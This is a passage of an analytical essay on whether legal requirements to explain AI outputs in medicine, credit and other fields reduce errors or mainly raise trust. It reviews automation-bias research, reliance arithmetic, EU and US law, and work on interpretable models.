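# Do Explanation Requirements for AI Systems Improve Safety or Mostly Build Trust?

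## What an explanation requirement is and how its effect is measured

An explanation requirement is a legal or regulatory duty to give someone reasons for an AI system's output. The recipient may be the system's user, who receives its advice and decides (such as a doctor, loan officer or judge), the affected person, whom the decision is about (the patient, borrower or defendant), or a regulator. Laws in several fields, including consumer lending, impose such duties. One justification is safety. The idea is that people who can see why a system gave an answer will notice when the answer is wrong. Critics reply that explanations mainly make people more willing to accept the system's answers, whether right or wrong.

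Suppose a program wrongly labels a chest X-ray "pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall) and, as an explanation, draws a box around one corner of the lung. The box may lead a doctor to look closely at that corner, find nothing and reject the diagnosis. It may also make the diagnosis more convincing, so that a doctor who would have hesitated now agrees. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) showed 33 doctors and medical students X-rays with several sorts of explanation. Half of the diagnoses were false, and half of the participants trusted the false ones. We can't tell from this result which effect a box has, because some participants would have accepted a false diagnosis without one. Finding out requires a comparison, and researchers can easily choose the wrong one.

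Whether the box helps the doctor is a separate question from whether it is faithful, meaning that it matches what actually produced the diagnosis inside the model. A faithful box can fail to help if the model relied on the corner it marks but the doctor doesn't see that nothing is there. It is also possible for an unfaithful box to help by luck. Whether a legal duty gets people explanations that are either faithful or useful is another separate question, since a company might comply with a text that is neither.

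### Who receives the explanation

The user gets the explanation while the case is still open, and so can stop a single wrong answer before it does harm. An affected person usually hears the reasons afterwards, but knows the facts of the case. A borrower who reads that a missed payment in March counted against the application knows whether that payment was missed, and can correct the record, appeal, or change something before applying again. However, the borrower cannot tell from one refusal letter whether the model errs often, or errs more for some groups than for others.

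Regulators, auditors, and developers preparing a release can examine many decisions at once and look for faults that no single case reveals. *Generalization of Artificial Intelligence Models in Medical Imaging* (2022) describes a neural network that told chest X-rays from abdominal ones with 100% accuracy. A heatmap over one chest image showed that the network had relied on the heart-monitor leads and the metal buttons of the patient's gown, rather than the lungs and bones a radiologist would use. The heatmap could not have helped a radiologist using the system that day catch an error, because the answer was right. But a developer or auditor could see from it that the network may fail on a patient without leads or buttons. Because the same explanation can be useless for catching errors in a single case and valuable in an audit, a finding about one recipient can't be assumed to hold for another.

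### The main kinds of explanation

Feature attribution scores how much each input pushed the output up or down. For a loan application it might give income a positive score and recent missed payments a large negative one. A heatmap does the same for a picture, using colour to mark the regions that affected the output most. The bounding box in the X-ray example is a cruder explanation that only draws a rectangle around the suspected site, much as a colleague would.

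A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. For example, a rejected applicant might learn that the bank's model would have approved the loan if they had owed 4,000 euros less. An explanation by similar examples shows the case alongside earlier ones, so that a doctor can judge whether a shadow on a scan resembles the shadows in those cases.

Written rationales give reasons in prose, either as a short report or as a chatbot's replies to questions. They can help a reader spot possible errors. In one of Wagner and Schlippe's sample displays, the diagnosis at the top was atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but the report beneath it described a small pneumothorax and otherwise clear lungs. A doctor who compared the two would have reason to be suspicious. The format of the rationale also seems to matter. The trade article *LLM Reasoning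 Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that in a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, while a list of candidate diagnoses, a format they know well, raised the risk that they would follow wrong suggestions.

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because a person can read its rules directly. A typical example is a points table that adds two points for age over 65 and three for low blood pressure. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, contrasts such models with after-the-fact methods, in which a second model approximates the first. The approximation can differ from the original. A points table needs no such approximation, though a doctor may still apply it to a patient it does not fit.

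### Automation bias and the kinds of reliance

Concern about people deferring to machines predates current AI. In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA studied the problem in aviation, where computers had begun to navigate, calculate fuel-efficient routes and diagnose faults. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in airline-style cockpits. They used the term for errors that arise when people treat automated cues as a replacement for vigilant searching and checking. It now refers more broadly to the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

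The errors come in two forms. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. A commission error happens when a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. Skitka measured both in 80 students doing a simulated flight task (*Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center). Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the gauges. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

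In research on AI advice, overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and overriding wrong advice. Overreliance does not always come from automation bias, since a doctor may check a scan carefully and still make the same mistake as the model.

Underreliance also does harm, and Hildt describes a possible case. A system in Copenhagen analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers when it detected a likely cardiac arrest. It was faster than the dispatchers and missed fewer arrests, but in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than dispatchers working alone. The system gave no reasons for its alerts. Hildt thinks this may have contributed, but nobody has tested it, and the system also raised a fairly high number of false alarms. If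 the missing reasons were the cause, an explanation that only built trust might have helped patients. Building trust becomes a problem when it also increases trust in wrong advice.

Whether an explanation reduces overreliance may depend on how hard the advice is to check. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, cites earlier work in which automation bias grew as the machine's output became harder to verify. This gives some reason to expect explanations to differ in their effect. *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (Stanford HAI, 2023) describes maze puzzles in which a highlighted route that visibly ran through a wall reduced overreliance, but turn-by-turn directions, which were as laborious to check as the maze was to solve, did not.

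### Why higher accuracy can hide missed errors

One way to test an explanation is to measure whether people make better decisions with it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance in some form, and 16 of them reported the accuracy of the final decisions. However, accuracy can rise even when people catch fewer of the AI's errors.

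Suppose a model chooses between two possible answers and is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, users follow 80% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. They follow the right advice in 64 cases and override 8 of the model's 20 errors, so they make 72 correct decisions.

If an explanation raises both rates by 10 points, users follow 72 of the 80 right answers and override 6 of the 20 wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 78%, but users catch fewer errors than before. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports a similar effect for feature-based explanations, which increased reliance whether the AI was right or wrong. A different explanation might move the rates to 85% for right answers and 45% for wrong ones. Accuracy would then be almost the same, at 79%, but users would catch 11 errors.

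| What users do | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions (of 100) | Errors caught (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide without explanations | 80% | 60% | 72 | 8 |
| Follow all advice more | 90% | 70% | 78 | 6 |
| Tell right from wrong better | 85% | 45% | 79 | 11 |
| Follow wrong advice much more | 90% | 90% | 74 | 2 |
| Follow everything | 100% | 100% | 80 | 0 |

In the fourth row the explanation has wiped out three quarters of the error catching, and accuracy still rises by two points.

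The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let *p* be the model's accuracy, *r* the share of right advice that users follow and *w* the share of wrong advice that they follow. With only two answers, overriding a wrong one always produces the right one, so

accuracy = *p*·*r* + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *w*).

If an explanation raises *r* by *a* and *w* by *b*, then

change in accuracy = *p*·*a* − (1 − *p*)·*b*.

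For the second row, this is 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.10, or 6 points. In the third row, *b* is negative (wrong advice loses 15 points), so the result is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 7 points. Because right answers are four times as common as wrong ones, the 5-point gain on right answers adds more to this total (4 points) than the 15-point loss on wrong ones (3 points).

By the same formula, one explanation can help with a good model and do harm with a bad one. When both rates rise equally, the change is (2*p* − 1)·*a*, which is positive when the model is right more than half the time. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derived the slope, 2*p* − 1, for people who cannot tell right advice from wrong. With such a model, their expected accuracy rises simply because they follow more advice, though it never exceeds the model's own. When an explanation raises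 the following of wrong advice more than that of right advice, the model must be more accurate to make up for it. An explanation that adds 5 percentage points to the following of right advice and 15 to the following of wrong advice breaks even at a model accuracy of 75%. With the same explanation and readers, an 80% accurate model leads to one more correct decision per hundred, and a 70% accurate model leads to one fewer.

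If the model stays at 80% accuracy, a rise from 72 to 78 correct decisions can fairly be called a safety gain, however it comes about. But by that standard the best row in the table is the last, where users follow everything and the human check does nothing. A human check is useful when the model turns out worse than anyone expected, say on a new scanner or on patients unlike those in its training data. If accuracy drops to 50% and users keep their habits, those who follow everything get 50 of 100 cases right. The users in the second row get 60, no better than they would have done without the explanation, and those in the third get 70.

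The number of errors caught is also not enough to judge an explanation, because a user who overrides every answer catches all 20 errors but gets the other 80 cases wrong. Both rates are needed, and the gap between them shows how well users tell right answers from wrong ones. That gap is 20 points without explanations, still 20 points when both rates rise together, and 40 points in the third row.

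The arithmetic simplifies in three ways. It treats every rejected error as corrected, which is guaranteed only when a task has two possible answers. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia still has to find the right one. Accuracy also gives a missed tumour the same weight as an unnecessary follow-up scan. Finally, the two rates are unlikely to stay fixed when the model changes, because people tend to follow systems they have found reliable. This makes the rare errors of a very good system harder to catch.

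Skitka's study of students shows the central pattern in real data, although it compared having an aid with having none and did not involve explanations. Students with the aid scored higher overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. However, they missed far more of the events on which the aid failed than students without it did.

### Trust ratings and better measures

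Many studies ask people how much they trust a system, or how useful and understandable they find its explanations. Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish trust, which is an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is what a person does with its advice. They say that time pressure or low self-confidence can produce reliance without trust. Skitka's results fit this distinction. The students who used the aid estimated that it announced events correctly about 81% of the time, below the actual 94%, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

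When trust and behaviour are correlated, higher trust can go with both better decisions and more overreliance. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared people's decisions with their ratings of how related they felt to the AI, on a scale that included questions on trust. Higher ratings were correlated with higher accuracy (0.26) and more overreliance (0.22). Both correlations are weak, but they are what one would expect if people who felt closer to the AI followed it more.

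Ratings have some value. Wagner and Schlippe's participants found heatmaps harder to understand than no explanation, and heatmaps also led to the most false diagnoses. But a hospital could not have learned from high clarity ratings that the participants' favourite, a bounding box with a written report, still ended in false diagnoses 32% of the time and partly false ones another 20%.

How often people agree with an AI system is not a very useful measure of an explanation's effect. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right two times in three and users who follow it two times in three. These users get every case right if they override only the model's errors, but only one in three if they override only its correct answers.

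A sound experiment therefore reports behaviour separately for right and wrong advice. It also needs a group that sees the advice without the explanation, because a comparison with people who had no AI mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the two effects within a single decision by revealing information in stages.

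Researchers disagree about whether participants should decide alone before seeing the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used this order. Unlike the simple overreliance rate, it lets an experimenter distinguish a doctor who abandoned a correct diagnosis from one who would have made the same mistake unaided. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no independent first judgement, and that people may cling to their initial guess. Most of this work is also limited by who took part. Of the 22 studies, 20 recruited laypeople or crowd workers, whose habits with unfamiliar tasks may be a poor guide to how a radiologist or a judge would behave.

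## What the law requires and how organisations have complied

Explanation requirements differ in who must give reasons, who receives them and what the recipient can do with them. Under most requirements now in force, the affected person must be given reasons after the decision. Fewer rules are meant to help the person using the system reject wrong advice before deciding the case, and the main European rules of this kind do not apply yet.

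### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

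The explanation requirement is in Article 15(1)(h), which says that the controller (the organisation responsible for the data) must, on request, provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decision. The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which is not binding on its own, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether people had a right to an explanation.

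The word "solely" seemed to leave a large gap. A credit agency could say that it only calculated a score and that the lender made the decision, but the lender had no information about how the score was calculated. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with someone.

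After SCHUFA, a lender whose staff routinely follow the score can't easily avoid Article 22 by pointing to their involvement. But this also means that the GDPR's explanation requirement applies mainly where users exercise little judgement, so it can do little to help them catch errors, which leaves that to the person affected by the decision.

### The Dun & Bradstreet case

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on what "meaningful information" has to include. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to tell CK how the assessment worked. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it owed her nothing beyond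 what it had already sent, which was a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

An Austrian federal court held in October 2019 that this was not enough for CK to understand how the agency had arrived at her score. The agency then gave her no further information. Even so, the City of Vienna, whose job was to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had done its duty. CK challenged that decision before Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed four items:

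- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as age bands

With these items, CK could have recalculated her own score. If, for example, the agency gave 12 points to people aged 25 to 30, she could check that she belonged in that band and that the formula turned her points into the score she received. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check that the information was accurate.

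The Vienna court had reason to want such a check. The information the agency sent CK showed very good credit standing, yet the profiling behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay 10 euros a month. If the profiling did produce that rating, the explanation was unfaithful, and the mismatch was noticed only because it was so obvious. A false explanation consistent with the refusal would have been much harder to detect.

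The Court of Justice required less than the expert had proposed. A controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Most people could not follow a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, so neither would meet that standard. But a controller must still explain a complex system. The Court derived this test from the purpose of the right. People who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively put their side of the case or contest it.

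The Court added that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation is practical, but it gives her less to check. Suppose the agency told CK that it would have rated her creditworthy at a different address. She could confirm that the agency had her address right and object to being judged by it, but she could not tell whether the model would have given that rating without running it herself.

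On paper, EU law requires explanations to be faithful, since they must describe what the controller "actually applied". The Court also held that if the real result differed from the one the agency had reported to CK, the agency must explain how it reached the real one. However, the affected person has no general way to verify the explanation.

Regulators and judges are in a better position, because of how the Court of Justice dealt with trade secrets. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, or other people's data, must hand the material to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much the affected person may see. National law cannot settle the matter in advance, so the Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. (American courts have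 sometimes been more accommodating: in *State v. Loomis*, in 2016, Wisconsin's highest court let judges use a secret risk score if it came with written warnings.)

### Consumer credit in the EU

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, goes further for borrowers. Article 18(8) gives consumers rights whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The assessment need not be fully automated, so a lender must honour these rights even if a loan officer approves each result.

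The consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can then express a view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The explanation is therefore linked to a review by a person, who may catch an error that the first assessment missed. This depends on what information the reviewer has beyond the original score, because a reviewer who sees only the same score and list of factors may agree with it.

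### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including credit scoring and recruitment, and Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety law, such as many medical devices. A provider develops the system, and a deployer uses it in its own work. The European Commission publishes the text as amended in July 2026, with a page for each provision, including *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 86*.

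Under Article 13, providers must make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and which known circumstances could reduce its accuracy. "When appropriate", the instructions must also describe its performance for particular groups of people. They must describe technical features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable". A provider might therefore comply without offering a heatmap or a counterfactual for each case.

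That may not be a great loss. Knowing that a system performs badly on images from portable scanners gives a radiologist a reason to distrust it on those images, which a heatmap may not do.

The stated aim of human oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight is partly meant to address risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) notes that these requirements include risk management, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity. Providers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, spot anomalies, interpret its outputs correctly, "remain aware" of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

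Article 14 comes closest of these duties to a rule about overreliance. But knowing that a system can be wrong may not be enough to prevent overreliance. Skitka's students knew that their automated aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors users must catch, so a provider could build every feature on the list without finding out how many wrong outputs users override.

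For one use, remote biometric identification, the Act bars deployers from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The reviewers need not receive any reasons from the system.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision about them is based on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

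This is a duty to explain the decision more than the model. An employer might tell a rejected applicant that software ranked 200 applications and placed theirs 85th for lack of experience, and that a recruiter read the top 30. The applicant would then know how the employer had used the system, but little about how it had produced the ranking. The right also does not cover most diagnostic AI, because those systems are classed as high-risk under Annex I. Patients whose scans a model misreads therefore usually could not use this right to get an explanation.

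Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), takes this to mean that where Article 86 and the GDPR's right to explanation overlap, only the GDPR right applies. Article 86 should therefore matter most when a person makes the decision with help from AI, since the GDPR right rarely covers such cases.

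BEUC sees the right as a way for consumers to detect mistakes and discrimination and then complain to a regulator. It wants guidelines requiring deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and warns that without clear guidance the right could become "a purely formal obligation". BEUC is a consumer lobby, but the vague wording of Article 86 gives its concern some support.

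### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed much of this. Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026, but will now apply to them from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The official reasons were delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

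The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which sits in a different chapter and applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. In practice, nobody can use it yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the Omnibus also postponed the section of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk. In *AI Omnibus* (2025), a slide presentation on its original proposal, the European Commission told national governments that Article 86 might already apply but would have no practical effect until some systems counted as high-risk. The final law postponed the same section, so the reasoning still holds.

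Under the amended transitional rules, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A lender that keeps using an unchanged scoring system from 2027 could therefore remain exempt from Article 86, though it would still have duties under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

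### Refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not specific enough. The lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision.

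Congress had several purposes in requiring lenders to give reasons. A Senate committee argued in a 1976 report that the requirement would discourage discrimination, show applicants where they fell short, and give them a chance to correct any mistaken information the lender had relied on. The last purpose is a form of error catching, though for errors in the data rather than in the model.

The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender to disclose the factors that actually counted most in its decision, even if the applicant would not see how they relate to creditworthiness. However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

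The commentary also accepts more than one way of choosing the principal reasons from a points-based score. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed. Or it can compare the applicant with everyone who applied. These methods can give different answers. Suppose an applicant scores 55 points and needs 75:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
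|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 8 | 26 | 6 |
| Payment history | 30 | 36 | 6 | 42 | 12 |
| Years in current job | 5 | 12 | 7 | 13 | 8 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces income and years in the job, while the second produces payment history and years in the job. Both notices are faithful, because each reports a real difference in points, but the applicant would check or improve different things depending on which notice they received.

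The problem is harder with a complex model. A points table adds up its factors separately, but in a machine-learning model the effect of income may depend on debt, age of accounts and dozens of other inputs. Lenders often use feature attribution to approximate how much each input mattered. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. It warned that lenders using approximations must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models.

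In 2023, the bureau issued a second circular about the checklist of common reasons on its sample forms. Lenders could not just tick the nearest item if it did not reflect the real reason. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the first as withdrawn, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, the withdrawal was not necessarily final, because the bureau was still reviewing its guidance. The National Consumer Law Center points out in *Consumer Financial Protection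 Act* that the bureau did not use its notice to question the content or conclusions of any of the documents.

Lenders must still give specific and true reasons after the withdrawal, because the circulars only interpreted the Act and Regulation B. But lenders no longer have a regulator's standing statement that an unvalidated approximation is not enough, which was the part of the guidance most directly about faithfulness.

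### Medical software in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Congress exempted certain software that supports clinicians' decisions, on several conditions. One is that a clinician can "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on the software. This explanation requirement is unusual because developers who do not meet it can still sell their product, though they may have to satisfy the FDA's rules for devices.

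The FDA's 2022 guidance was clearly meant to have clinicians catch errors. It recommended that developers describe the algorithm, the data behind it and the results of clinical tests in plain language. It also recommended that the software show which of the patient's data it used and flag anything missing. The agency considered independent review unrealistic in emergencies, when clinicians have no time for it.

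The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 to be more permissive about software that gives a single recommendation. It said it would not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option was clinically appropriate and the product met the other conditions, including independent review. This makes the explanation more important, because a clinician who sees one option has no alternatives on the screen to compare it with.

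The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. A program that labels chest X-rays is a device even if it comes with a good explanation of its labels, so its developer must satisfy the FDA in other ways, such as with evidence of performance. Independent review works only if the clinician can assess the reasons for a recommendation without repeating the software's whole analysis. That is easier when the recommendation is based on a published guideline and three lab results than when it is based on a pattern in thousands of data points.

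A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covers electronic health record systems. Since January 2025, it has applied to developers that seek federal certification for software with decision support. They must give users access to 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its intended use, its training data, how well it performed in tests and whether anyone checked it for fairness.

These facts describe the tool as a whole. A hospital could learn from them that nobody had tested a sepsis predictor on children, but not why the predictor raised an alert for one patient. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing this requirement as part of wider cuts to certification rules.

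### What organisations have handed over

Most evidence on compliance comes from disputes, which are a skewed sample because people who receive a satisfactory explanation have no reason to sue. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) examined cases before courts and data protection authorities across the EU. The parties argued over whether the right applied at all, how much an explanation had to contain, and how to balance the right against other interests, such as trade secrets.

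Uber's dispute with its drivers shows how an organisation can contest the first point. Drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud asked why. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases, which would have put the decisions outside Article 22. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for the drivers, finding that this human involvement was little more than symbolic. The drivers had to win that argument before they could get the reasons for the closures.

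CK's case suggests how slow the process can be. More than five years passed between the Austrian judgment in her favour and the ruling in Luxembourg, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. By then, an explanation could hardly help her get the phone contract. The ruling failed as a way of correcting that decision, but it may still help others by clarifying what companies have to explain.

Some organisations may fail to comply because of the limits of available methods rather than reluctance. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya, Huber and colleagues, 2024) examines what several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability, would require of an explanation method. It concludes that each area calls for different properties and that existing methods do not fully meet the requirements, mainly because of weaknesses in correctness (faithfulness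 to the model) and confidence estimates. If this is right, a company could make an honest effort to comply and still give people explanations that are partly false.

Górski argued in 2026 that credit decisions need legal justification as well as explanation. An explanation identifies the factors that produced the result, while a justification has to show that the lender was entitled to use them. For example, the Consumer Credit Directive bars lenders from using social media data to assess creditworthiness. If a lender wrote, "We refused your application mainly because of your posts on social media," the explanation could be clear, specific and faithful to the model, but the refusal would still be unlawful. An applicant who knows only the factors must work out alone whether the lender was allowed to use them.

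### What the duties aim at

The rules fall roughly into groups by what they are for, although some have more than one purpose.

| Duty | Who informs whom | Main aim | What it could bring to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller to affected person | Contesting decisions | Wrong personal data, irrelevant factors |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender to borrower | Contesting decisions | The same, with a review by a person |
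| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Provider to deployer and its staff | Catching errors | Wrong outputs, before anyone acts on them |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | Contesting decisions | Wrong facts, improper use of the system |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Lender to applicant | Accountability, contesting decisions | Wrong data, signs of discrimination |
| FDA exemption | Developer to clinician | Catching errors | Recommendations without a sound basis |
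| Health IT rule | Developer to hospital and clinicians | Catching errors, accountability | Tools unsuited to the patients |

Duties meant to help people contest decisions can catch only some of a model's errors. A borrower who is wrongly refused a loan has a motive to ask why, but one who is wrongly approved does not, even if the debt later proves ruinous. A company that learned about its model only from complaints would therefore miss the loans it should have refused.

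No known study has measured wrong decisions before and after an explanation requirement took effect. Such a study would be difficult because the American duty to explain credit refusals is about fifty years old, so there is no recent period without it to use for comparison. Lenders also rarely find out whether the people they refused would have repaid, which makes wrongful refusals hard to count. Judging whether refusal notices help borrowers requires other kinds of evidence.

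The European timetable offers a better opportunity, because researchers could record how often users override high-risk systems, and how often they are right to, before and after December 2027. Older systems that stay outside the AI Act could serve as a comparison group if their owners collected the same data. The comparison would be imperfect because the AI Act introduces many duties at once, so any improvement might come from better testing or data rather than from explanations.

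## Four views of what explanations achieve

Without such studies, people argue about explanation requirements mainly from how they think explanations work. Some researchers think explanations let people catch errors, while others think they mostly produce trust. A third group says the effect depends on whether an explanation makes checking the advice easier than doing the task. Many lawyers and philosophers think catching errors is the wrong test of an explanation's value, because they believe institutions owe reasons to the people they judge. Several writers combine parts of these views.

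### Explanations catch errors

The best-known example is a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86 for ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, scored 0.77. The researchers also tried a program that learned readable rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could see that one of its rules rated patients with asthma as less likely to die of pneumonia.

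The rule was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model trained on those records would have rated them as low risk, so hospitals using it to decide who could go home might have sent away the people who most needed treatment. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because asthma patients in those records had received intensive care too.

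The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received faster treatment, and the networks rated them as low risk too. The team therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let them fix it by changing one number.

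Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on the records of 14,199 patients. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

risk score = baseline + *f*(age) + *f*(asthma) + … + terms for a few pairs of features

Age, for example, took about 0.25 off the score of patients under 50 and added about 0.35 for those 85 and over. The asthma term lowered the score again, as did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the researchers suspected had the same cause. An expert could delete any of these terms or redraw it by hand. The model scored 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, a method whose models people usually can't read. The 1990s neural networks may have been slightly better, since they had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data and the new model beat it by 0.014. Making the model readable therefore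 reduced its accuracy little, if at all.

The argument has three premises:

1. A model can do well in tests while relying on a pattern that will cause harm in use.
2. If people can see what the model relies on, someone who knows the field can recognise the harmful pattern.
3. That person can then repair the model or refuse to use it.

If all three premises hold, readable models let people remove errors that ordinary testing leaves in. The second premise is the weakest. Doctors spotted the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, and they might not have noticed a harmful rule that matched their expectations. The reader must also know what the model is for. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) points out that the pneumonia model is good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen to patients under normal care. It needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatments.

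The system's developers caught this error before any doctor had used the system. They found it by reading a different model, since nobody had explained the neural networks. The case is therefore better evidence for readable models and careful audits than for attaching a reason to each output.

Rudin (2018) argues for this distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A black box is a model whose workings are too complex for people to follow or are kept secret by a company. Rudin reasons that if a second model, built to explain the black box, imitated it perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches the original 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the reader cannot tell which.

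A model that imitates a black box's outputs very well can still give false reasons for them. Suppose a black box predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in American data. A second model could reproduce most of its predictions from race, and a defendant would then read that race was the reason for their score, even though the black box never used race.

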